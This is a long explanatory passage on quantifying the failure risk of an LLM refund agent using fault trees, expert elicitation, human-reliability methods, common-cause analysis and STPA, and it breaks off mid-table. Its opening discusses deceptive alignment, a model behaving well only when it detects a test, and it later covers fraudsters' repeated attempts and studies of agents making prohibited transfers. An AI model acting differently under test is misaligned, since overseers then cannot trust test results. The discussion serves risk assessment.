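Test results are also a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme case called deceptive alignment, in which a model uses clues to tell whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. They raise this as a possibility and present no evidence of it.

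The 3/n rule covers only requests drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and a model that can tell tests from real requests in effect faces two distributions. Suppose all of the shop's test orders have the customer name "Test Customer". Even 30,000 tests without a failure would then give no bound on how often the model fails for other customers.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then using rare-event methods to estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. This requires estimation methods that work far beyond single tokens. The refund shop can more easily check a random sample of real proposals after the model makes them. Nothing in the model's input then distinguishes a test from ordinary use, unless the checking leaves a trace there. This is suitable only where the shop can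 tolerate the mistakes it finds.

### Attackers

Estimating the risk from a fraudster requires the model's failure rate on the fraudster's messages and the number of messages the fraudster can send. The average failure rate over an operational profile of ordinary customer requests doesn't measure this risk, because a fraudster chooses messages that might make the model fail.

If the attempts have separate chances p₁, p₂ and so on, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

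1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and they found that it can be high even when no single request has a high chance of success. With a 1% chance per attempt, it rises quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The calculated probability can be too high or too low. If the model always gives the same answer to the same message, sending that message 100 times is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 63%, and could reuse a message that works. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt and left adaptive ones to later work.

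The refund shop should give fraud its own branch in the fault tree, because the probability of a wrong refund there depends on how many times the fraudster tries instead of on the usual mix of requests. The shop can limit the number of attempts. If the harness accepts at most three refund requests per order, a 1% chance per attempt gives about a 3% chance per order that the model proposes a wrong refund. The limit helps less if the fraudster can cheaply place more orders.

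## Failure probabilities from expert judgement and human-error methods

Suppose the refund shop plans to sell concert tickets too, and wants to know beforehand how often the agent will propose a wrong ticket refund. It has no past ticket requests to test on, so it has to rely on somebody's judgement for the value of M in the fault tree.

The probabilities that a language model computes for each token cannot substitute for failure probabilities. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), they measure how well a text fits the model and do not directly estimate how often something will go wrong in use. For example, if the model misreads the policy and writes that the customer is owed 40 dollars, it may then give the token "40" a probability of 99% when it fills in the amount, even though the refund is wrong.

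### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting probability estimates from people who know a subject. Touzet and colleagues suggest it for AI events that have no historical data. They also suggest precautions against known biases, including a varied panel and training in how to state probabilities. One such bias is that people tend to overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind. For example, a manager who has just read about an agent's spectacular mistake may guess too high.

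In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the answers and reasons, and they can then revise their estimates. Suppose three employees put M for tickets at 1%, 3% and 10%. The third explains that organisers often reschedule concerts, and the returns policy doesn't mention this. The others may raise their estimates after reading this explanation.

It helps to give experts a familiar point of comparison. In a question template from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts read about the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical model can solve consistently. They then estimate how often a given kind of attacker would succeed at one step of an attack with that model's help, and give a range and their confidence in it. The shop could ask, "The agent gets 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests wrong. How many of 1,000 ticket requests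 would it get wrong, at least and at most?"

### Running the ranges through the tree

Suppose the experts settle on a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for M and 0.05 to 0.5 for R, while G stays at 0.05 and D at 0.00001. The lowest values give a probability of 0.000035 for a wrong refund and the highest give 0.00251, about 70 times as much. But M and R are unlikely to be at the same end of their ranges.

Monte Carlo simulation shows how likely the values in between are. Software picks M and R at random from their ranges, calculates the top event, and repeats this thousands of times. If the picks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that M is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.05 and 0.1, the results are:

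| Result | Probability per request | Wrong refunds at 1,000 ticket requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs are below | 0.00006 | One every 16 days |
| Median | 0.00026 | One every 4 days |
| Average | 0.00039 | One every 2.6 days |
| 5% of runs are above | 0.0012 | 1.2 a day |

The simulation adds no information about tickets, so its results are only as good as the experts' ranges. It also draws M and R independently. If a model that proposes badly also reviews badly, high values of M and R will occur together, and the upper end of the simulated range will be higher.

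Touzet and colleagues reproduce the risk analyst Paté-Cornell's scale for how fully an analysis reports uncertainty. A single best estimate, like the shop's 0.00011, is at level 3 of 5. Level 4 is one curve that combines all the uncertainty. Level 5 is a family of curves, and the distance between them can show how much the experts disagree. The shop could produce a similar family by running the simulation once with each expert's ranges.

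### Correcting an estimate with data

Touzet and colleagues also recommend Bayesian updating, with an expert's estimate as the prior. Suppose the experts' average estimate of M for tickets is 4%, and the shop gives it the weight of 50 checked requests, as if they had seen 2 wrong proposals in 50. After the launch, staff check 200 ticket requests and find 3 wrong proposals. The new estimate is

(2 + 3) / (50 + 200) = 0.02.

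If the shop had instead given the experts' estimate the weight of 5,000 requests, the result would be (200 + 3) / (5,000 + 200) = 0.039, and the 200 real requests would have barely changed it. An overconfident expert can therefore distort the estimate more than one who guesses badly but admits to being unsure.

### Likelihood bands for AI scenarios

Probabilistic risk assessment combines diagrams such as fault trees with estimates of likelihood and severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) applies it to general-purpose AI systems and their effects on society. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and write scenarios in which each could lead to harm. They then rate each scenario's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8.

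Wisakanto and colleagues use broad likelihood bands to avoid false precision about events that have never happened. Level 8 covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and level 0 covers anything less likely than 1 in a trillion. The seven levels in between cover eleven powers of ten, so some must be wider than a factor of ten.

To choose a level, assessors break the scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each one given the step before:

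P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused).

Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1 gives 0.001. If the assessors can only place each value within a tenfold range, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest, so the product is less certain than any of the estimates.

The levels apply to a whole assessment period. At 10,000 requests a day, the refund agent is almost certain to pay at least one wrong refund in a year, so it would be at level 8. It would also be at level 8 if it paid one wrong refund a year instead of 400.

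When several people assess a system, they first work independently, then compare their assumptions wherever their estimates differ widely. The final result uses the highest estimate that remains after this discussion. This guards against underestimating a risk, but a larger team will tend to produce a higher estimate because it is more likely to include a pessimist. If the individual estimates are accurate, the final results are likely to be too high on average.

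Nobody seems to have tested such estimates for AI systems against later outcomes. Touzet and colleagues describe expert elicitation as "difficult to validate externally". Wisakanto and colleagues had experts review their method. The reviewers liked how it breaks scenarios into steps but suggested exercises to calibrate assessors beforehand. The accompanying workbook was an early version that had only begun user testing.

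An expert's probability estimates would be simple to test for common events. If the estimates are accurate, about a tenth of the events given a 10% chance should happen. Events given a one-in-a-million chance would happen too rarely to test the estimates this way.

### The human operator

Safety engineers already had to account for human operators, whose errors depend on context. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that a person will make an error in a given task. A review of the field by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found 72 potentially relevant tools and acronyms and excluded 37 of them from further study.

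Swain and Guttmann developed THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), one of the best-known human-error methods, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. As the consultancy Risktec (2022) describes it, the analyst divides a task into steps, such as reading an instruction and finding the right switch, and looks up an error probability for each step in a handbook. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for conditions such as stress. Risktec says that THERP stands up to audit but takes a lot of time.

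HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which Williams first outlined in 1985, is quicker. The analyst chooses one of a few general task types, each with a nominal error probability, then identifies the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect applies.

For example, a routine, well-practised task has a nominal error probability of 0.02, and a shortage of time has a maximum multiplier of 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of the full effect applies, the error probability is

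0.02 × ((11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1) = 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

The bracket equals 1 at a proportion of 0, so the condition has no effect, and 11 at a proportion of 1. Each further condition has its own bracket, and the analyst multiplies them all. Three conditions as strong as this one would give 2.5, which is not a probability, so analysts have to cap the result at 1.

The 0.4 is a judgement. If one analyst chose 0.2 and another 0.8, their results would be 0.06 and 0.18.

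Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) reported the pilot phase of an international study that compared human reliability methods with the performance of real crews in a control-room simulator. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011) published the second phase. Such studies can show whether a method correctly predicts which tasks are hard, but they can't confirm low error probabilities. If twelve crews all performed a task correctly, the 95% upper bound on the error probability would still be about 22%. In a later American study, several teams applied each method, and analysts used parts of the methods differently, which could change the results.

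### What would carry over to a model

HEART applies directly to people who work alongside a model. If an employee replaced the refund agent's reviewing instance, 98 of every 100 proposals would need no correction. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, a blog post by the consultancy Human Reliability, names this as a factor in error, because people respond badly when they rarely need to intervene. According to a personal wiki page on *performance shaping factors*, new factors for AI-assisted work, such as how well people's trust matches the system's reliability, have "no empirical basis for their values".

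Applying the method to the model itself is more speculative. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, paired twelve recognised causes of human error with equivalents for agents. Here are four:

| Human cause | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | The task needs more context than the agent can process |
| Distraction | Something in the input makes the agent neglect its policies |
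| Pressure | The agent puts speed ahead of accuracy |
| Lack of resources | The agent has no access to the right tool |

The list is a reasonable source of conditions to test, but it has no multipliers. Some of the pairs are also loosely matched. The table pairs a lack of assertiveness with output that is not relevant enough for the next component, while the text pairs it with an agent losing track of its instructions among many rules.

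Some studies use language models as tools for human reliability analysis. *KRAIL* (2024) uses a model to estimate human error probabilities, and *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao and Tong, 2026) uses models to simulate teams of people. Neither study measures how often the models fail as components.

Researchers have measured one of the likely conditions, ambiguous instructions, several times. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested agents with email, calendar and ticket tools on tasks that contained traps. The agents caused harmful side effects in 38.8% of runs with ambiguous tasks and 8.4% of runs with other traps, a ratio of about 4.6. The 8.4% is not a nominal rate, because those tasks also contained traps. Of the 337 runs with side effects, 252 also achieved what the user wanted, so a test that checked only for success would have missed most of them.

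*LPS-Bench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. When a harmless request was ambiguous, 7.35% of the completed runs were safe, a lower rate than in any category that involved an attacker.

The third study shows why such figures are hard to turn into a table of multipliers. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often two models with access to tools attempted or made prohibited transfers:

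| Condition | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 85% | 76% |

The multiplier for ambiguity is about 1.35 for Llama. For Mistral, no multiplier can raise a baseline of 0% to 76%. The true baseline may not be zero, since no failures in 50 runs would be consistent with a rate of up to about 6%, but the multiplier would then be at least 13. The number of runs is also unclear, because the paper gives 50 for each condition, but 63% of 50 is not a whole number.

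Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the HEART table for language models that lists nominal error rates for types of task and tested multipliers for conditions such as long conversations, ambiguous requests and unfamiliar tools.

The refund shop could make its own small table of multipliers. It could take 500 past requests for which staff have already worked out the correct refund, and run them once unchanged, once with each condition added, and once with both. If the agent got 10 of the plain requests wrong, 30 of the ambiguous versions and 20 of the versions with a long conversation, the multipliers would be 3 and 2. HEART multiplies them, so it would predict 60 errors with both conditions together. If the agent made 125, the two conditions make each other worse, and the shop should not multiply them.

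### Thin data, tired people and new versions

A common objection to human reliability methods is that their tables rest on little data. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to answer this with a large review of human performance data from nuclear plants and elsewhere, which fills 27 tables. Its newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, uses 20 conditions that the agency calls performance-influencing factors. Many of these, such as noise, heat and resistance to movement, have no obvious meaning for a language model.

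A language model also differs from a tired person in ways that affect the calculation. The HEART formula assumes that a condition can apply partially and that its effect grows smoothly as it applies more fully. Bellay and colleagues point out that small changes in a model's input can produce large changes in its output, so a model might cope with a long conversation up to some length and then suddenly fail. The shop can also remove a model's "fatigue" by starting a new session, whereas a tired person has to rest.

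A table of multipliers, like test results, goes out of date when the model changes. A handbook from 1983 is still useful for human operators because they change slowly. The difference between Llama and Mistral suggests that the multipliers may change as much as the nominal rate. However, a model is much easier to retest than a person, and the shop could rerun its 500 requests on the new version overnight.

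People can check and correct a stated estimate, which is one argument for using these methods. Touzet and colleagues make a version of this argument for quantitative estimates, which people can compare with incident records, experiments and forecasts. They also warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers that look precise.

The reply is convincing for the concert tickets, because a few days of sales would show whether 4% was roughly right. It is much weaker for a scenario that assessors put at one in a billion, because that estimate could be a thousand times too low and the system might be retired before anyone found out.

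## Failures that occur together

Most of the refund agent's total of 0.00011 is the product of M (the model proposes a wrong refund), R (the reviewing instance passes it) and G (the amount is within the limit). The shop measured R as 0.1 on planted errors, but the proposing and reviewing instances are the same model and may make the same mistakes, so R could be higher for errors the model makes itself.

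### When an AND gate can multiply

An analyst can multiply the probabilities of two events under an AND gate only if the events are independent, meaning that one does not change the probability of the other. Two pumps that wear out at random times are nearly independent.

Two instances of the same model probably do not fail independently. Suppose the returns policy counts 30 days from the order date, but the model counts them from the delivery date. One instance proposes refunds for customers who are a few days too late, and a second instance, reviewing the proposals, approves them because it counts the same way. If the reviewer were tested with planted errors of another kind, such as a 45-dollar refund on a 20-dollar order, it could catch 90% of them and still miss nearly every date error.

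If the reviewer passes 90% of its twin's errors instead of 10%, the total becomes

0.02 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.00001 = 0.00091,

which is about eight times the original 0.00011. The shop would pay about nine wrong refunds a day instead of one, although the gates and the minimal cut sets are the same as before.

The R in the tree should cover only small overpayments, because the 50-dollar rule stops large ones anyway. A reviewer that notices a 400-dollar mistake but not a 15-dollar one could have a low R over all the model's errors and a high R on the errors that cost the shop money.

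### Independently written programs

Duplicate hardware is useful because physical wear tends to make components fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report from a NASA-led group, points out that this reasoning does not carry over to software, whose failures come from design faults. Duplicate hardware can also share a design fault. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

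One experiment tested N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority's output. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, any two programs will both fail on one input in a million.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs per input with those of a trusted reference program.

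Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a recalculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary human mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not attribute the shared faults to the specification, which had already been debugged in earlier use. One of their hypotheses was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

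Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs, about 17 times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply a rate of about 0.000001 for groups of three, hundreds of times lower than for a single program.

Knight and Leveson's critics, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, said a more rigorous development method would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had not tested independence in their own experiments, and that the NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. They also limited their claim to the one problem they had studied.

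Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models that write and run code. It used the same specification with 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger.

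Using different agent software often did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of faulty programs, each pair from two different agent tools, and in 87 pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence for the approach. However, one very poor program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of that 387 average. Voting works well against a single bad program like this, but it does nothing about a fault that two of the three programs share. The 5,452 groups of three that failed averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program has alone.

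### Two instances of one model

These experiments concern programs that models wrote in advance. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents both fail the same task. A behavioural contract is a set of rules that software can check, and an agent fails if it breaks any mandatory rule. The tasks, which the preprint calls missions, included calculating order totals, applying a refund policy and checking transactions against a watchlist. Ordinary code did the scoring, so no model's judgement could affect the results.

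In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second. The first was always Mistral Small 24B, and the second was the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor. Each combination ran on 6,000 missions, for 18,000 in total. The researchers fixed the hypotheses and sample sizes in advance.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
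|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 107 |

Two instances of Mistral Small failed together on 36.3% of missions, and when at least one failed, both did 90.0% of the time. If their failures had been independent, these figures would have been 14.6% and about 24%.

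The 90.0% is a share of the missions where either agent failed, whereas R, the reviewer's miss rate, is a share of the cases where the first agent was wrong. The second agent failed in 92.0% of the missions where the first did (2,177 of 2,366), but that isn't R either, because the second agent was doing its own part of the task and did not have to judge whether the first was right. It could fail by leaving out a mandatory disclaimer, for instance. The 0.9 in the refund example is invented, and the shop would have to measure its own value.

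The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It is 1 if the failures are independent. Switching to a different model reduced it from 784 to 131 or 107, and the reduction was significant in all three system designs the researchers tried. Switching to a different vendor as well made no consistent difference. The different-vendor pair looks worse than the same-vendor pair by the share of missions only because Ministral 8B, a weaker model, often failed alone, which makes the share smaller.

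Even two models from different vendors were far from independent. They failed together on 33.1% of missions, and independence would have given 14.0%.

Some of the effect may have come from the first agent's bad output spoiling the second agent's input. But the same pattern appeared in two other designs where the agents worked separately and never saw each other's output. A pair of Mistral Small agents also stayed the same in every condition, and its results did not change when other agents did.

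Other limitations are harder to remove. The "same vendor" and "different vendor" conditions each use only one model, and both models differ from Mistral Small in ability as well as identity. All agents worked under the same constraints, including a 160-token output limit, and these constraints could have caused some of the shared failures. The failure rates, between 37% and 51%, are also much higher than the refund agent's 2%. In a smaller test with Grok 4.5 as the first agent, Grok failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions, but Mistral Small, the second agent, failed on all 33. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together on about 2 missions. Grok handed off to Mistral Small, so some of the 33 may be errors that Grok passed on.

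Dependence between failures can help in a chain where both agents must succeed, because failures on the same mission spoil fewer missions than failures on different ones. The two instances of Mistral Small both succeeded on 59.7% of missions, whereas multiplying their success rates gives 38.1%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain when failures overlap, though it overestimates the benefit of a backup or a reviewer.

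### A bound without independence

An analyst who doesn't want to assume independence can calculate the worst case instead. For m agents with success probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The worst case is that no two agents ever fail on the same task, so their failures add up. With four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the failures could cover every task, and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

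The refund agent's tree has the same problem. If the shop knows nothing about how the reviewer handles its twin's errors, R could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the total anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.00101.

Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range by measuring how often agents succeed together. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 combinations. Software searches for the probabilities of these combinations that make it least likely that all four agents succeed, while still agreeing with the measurements within sampling error. This gives a lower limit, or certified floor, on the probability that all four succeed. The limit assumes nothing about how the agents' failures depend on each other, but it does assume that the missions are independent.

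They applied this to four workers running the same model on 717 missions, separate from the main 18,000. All four succeeded on 53.3% of the 717. The floor calculated from the success rates of each worker and each pair was 0.2455. Including the rates for each group of three raised it to 0.4116.

A team that has run the whole system can get a better lower limit on its success rate by counting successes directly. With 53.3% of 717 missions successful, an ordinary 95% lower limit is about 0.50. The bounding method is useful when a team has measured the parts together but has not run the complete system. Its lower limit applies to one mix of tasks and one set of model versions, and no longer holds when either changes.

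The researchers warn against filling the gap with a standard statistical model of correlated failures. In two artificial cases they constructed, each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time, so data on individuals and pairs cannot distinguish the cases. But all three succeed together 39.2% of the time in one case and 33.0% in the other, while the standard model gives 39.2% for both. In the second case, the model's 95% lower limit was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in only 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number.

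### The beta-factor

Safety engineers often use a simpler correction, the beta-factor (β). It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause shared with its backup. If each of two pumps fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both pumps, and the second is the probability that both fail separately. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, meaning that a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the total is 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 it would be if failures were independent. In a fault tree, the analyst draws the shared cause as its own basic event, joined by an OR gate to the AND gate for the separate failures.

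The shop could adapt this to its reviewer. Suppose a fraction β of the model's wrong proposals come from a weakness that the reviewing instance shares, so that it always passes them, and it passes 10% of the rest:

R = β + (1 − β) × 0.1.

With β = 0.1, R is 0.19 and the total nearly doubles to 0.0002. An R of 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 0.89.

The formula also shows why adding reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. If β is 0.5, one reviewer passes 55% of wrong proposals, two together pass 50.5% and three together pass 50.05%, because shared failures let half of the wrong proposals through regardless of the number of reviewers.

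Tunctürk and colleagues use a version of the beta-factor from the safety standard IEC 61508, in which β is a fraction of the stronger component's failure rate. With the counts from the behavioural-contracts experiment, this version gives a β of about 0.98 for two instances of Mistral Small, 0.96 for the same-vendor pair and 0.89 for the different-vendor pair. The models failed the tasks in that experiment very often, so the shop should not copy these values, but they suggest that a β of 0.1 could be far too low for language models.

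### Three models and a vote

Tunctürk and colleagues studied a majority vote on chemical hazard codes among models from three vendors, which tests redundancy between the models. None of the models failed on substances with a single code. The table's second column covers the seven substances with several codes, and the third gives HIP-LLM ranges for a mix of 20% single-code and 80% multi-code substances.

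| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.082 to 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.339 to 0.377 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 0.012 to 0.050 |

The vote was much better than the two weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. This is what the arithmetic predicts. If three models fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, the probability that at least two fail is

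ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

If a is zero, the vote fails with probability bc, the chance that the two weaker models fail together and outvote the one that is right. Here that is 0.10 × 0.43, or about 4%. A designer choosing between a vote and a single model should therefore compare the vote with the best model, as the paper recommends. A vote is useful mainly because a team may not know in advance which model is best.

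The voting software can also fail. If it fails with probability v and at least two models fail with probability F, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × F.

The system's failure probability can never be lower than v, the voter's own failure probability, however many models vote. Assuming that the voter fails on 5% of requests raised the estimated range for the whole system to 0.083–0.108, with a lower end no better than Gemini's. The 5% is an assumption, but the vote's only wrong answer did come from how the voting rule handled a missing reply.

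Varying the beta-factor from 0 to 1 also made little difference. With a perfect voter, the upper end of the range rose only from 0.061 to 0.071. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because β here scales the failure rate of the strongest model, and that rate is close to zero. The formula cannot represent a weakness that Gemini and Qwen share but GPT-5-mini lacks, which is the kind that would defeat the vote.

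The data are not enough to tell whether Gemini and Qwen share a cause of failure. If they failed independently, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, and there were no such runs. But the 267 usable calls covered only nine substances. Of the seven substances with several codes, Gemini failed on one and Qwen on three, and there is a four in seven chance that these would not overlap. When the researchers counted substances instead of calls, the ranges for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped too much for the study to distinguish them.

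### What a second model buys

Redundancy between models protects against one of them being unusually bad and catches mistakes that the models do not share. Any further benefit depends on how often one model accepts another's mistakes, which someone has to measure on the system's own errors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for extremely reliable systems, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The refund shop's errors, however, are common enough to collect. It can show the reviewing instance 200 wrong proposals that the model really made and count how many pass.

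If 180 pass, R is 0.9, and the reviewer prevents only one wrong refund a day. Each refund is at most 50 dollars, so reviewing 10,000 proposals is worth at most half a cent per proposal. The shop could then test a different reviewer model on the same 200 proposals. The behavioural-contracts results make a lower R likely, but they suggest that the new reviewer will still pass many more errors than if the failures were independent.

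A system can also use redundancy to stop when two components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red if its two programs gave different results. The shop could have a second model work out the refund without seeing the first proposal, and send the request to a person if the two differ. This catches every error that only one model makes, but it gives staff more work and lets identical errors through.

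None of this helps when the database returns the wrong order, unless the second model looks up the order separately. For mistakes about dates, the shop might do better with a few lines of ordinary code that compare the request date with the order date, since code is not prone to the same errors as a model. But the code and the model can still fail for the same reason. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous passage in the specification, and if the returns policy is unclear about when the 30 days begin, the programmer may misread it in the same way as the model.

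## Accidents in which no component fails

In the refund shop's fault tree, every wrong refund starts with a fault in the model or the database. Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who tested independently written programs with Knight, argues that many accidents start in another way. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* is the main source for the argument, which runs as follows:

1. An accident can happen even though every component does what its designers specified.
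2. Analysts who use FMEA or fault trees search for accidents by starting from failures.
3. They will therefore miss accidents that involve no failure.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) gives a stronger summary of her view, that most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. It would be hard to show that most accidents begin this way, but a list of failures is incomplete if any do.

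### A landing at Warsaw

Thomas (2018) describes the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993. The aircraft's software blocked the wheel brakes, spoilers and reverse thrusters until it detected that the aircraft was on the ground, which it did by checking for at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind, so one side touched down first, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The reverse thrusters did not deploy for 9 seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured.

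The software had done what its designers intended, so an analyst listing ways for it to break its specification would have had no reason to include "applies the 6.3-ton rule correctly". The specification was arguably at fault, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

FMEA starts from failures, but fault trees do so only partly, because they can also include a component working as designed, like the drawbridge. An analyst could have put "less than 6.3 tons on one strut" under "the reverse thrusters deploy too late", but the method would not have prompted anyone to think of a crosswind landing. Analysts using fault trees can therefore include such accidents, but may miss them.

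### An outdated policy page

Pan and colleagues describe a similar case with a language model. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no component, considered alone, seems to have failed.

The refund agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 but leaves the old policy page in its document store. A customer asks to return a 40-dollar shirt after 45 days. The search tool returns the old page because it best matches the question. The model reads the page correctly and proposes a 40-dollar refund. The reviewing instance reads the same page and approves the refund, which is under the limit.

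Whether this involved a failure depends on the specification. The search tool worked if it only has to return the best match, but failed if it has to return the policy in force. The model's proposal also counts as "wrong content" if the shop judges it by what the customer was owed, in which case M, the event that the model proposes a wrong refund, has occurred. The shop would be right to count this error, but its staff might then look for the cause in the model, even though a better model would have proposed the same 40 dollars.

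Reid and colleagues make the same point about teams of agents, which may be unsafe even if each agent is safe. Testing components is still useful, but the shop also has to test them together, with the documents they will use.

### What the agent does after a refusal

The shop's tree also leaves out what happens after a barrier works. When the 50-dollar rule blocks a refund, the harness adds a notice of this to the model's text, and the model continues from there. It might tell the customer that a person has to decide, or it might propose a smaller refund or a voucher, each of which the shop's rules permit. The barrier has stopped one action, but whether it prevents the loss depends on what the agent does next.

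This can change the numbers considerably. On the tree's figures for the model and the reviewing instance, and with 95% of wrong refunds over the limit, the rule stops

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0019

of all requests, or 19 a day. If the agent got a smaller wrong refund through after a tenth of these refusals, the shop would pay 1.9 more wrong refunds a day, on top of the 1.1 in the original tree.

A fault tree has no loops, so the analyst would have to draw each further attempt as a separate event. Dynamic gates, which handle the order of events, still require a list of those attempts. The probability of 0.05 that a wrong refund is within the limit (event G) applies only to first proposals. After a refusal, the next amount is likely to be lower, so the shop can't use the same probability again.

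Shefa and Topcu describe a related problem in electrical substations, which operate independently until one shuts down. Its load then shifts to its neighbours, which can overload and fail in turn. For such cases they favour Functional Failure Identification and Propagation (FFIP), in which an analyst assigns each component several working and failed states and simulates how a fault spreads. But the simulation starts from a fault, so it would not find the outdated policy page unless the analyst had already counted the page as a fault. FFIP also needs a short list of states for each component, which is hard to write for a language model.

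### Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson has been developing a method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004. It treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller relies on a process model, which represents the process's current state. According to Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, accidents often happen when this model is wrong. At Warsaw, the software's process model wrongly represented the aircraft as still in the air.

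Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into steps, which the refund shop could carry out like this:

1. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, such as paying money the shop does not owe, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, meaning who controls what and what feedback comes back. The model controls proposals, the harness controls payments and the staff control the policy.
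3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe.
4. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about, and writes constraints to prevent it.

The third step covers four types of unsafe control action. The last row of this table assumes that the agent can also pause a customer's instalment payments.

| Type | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
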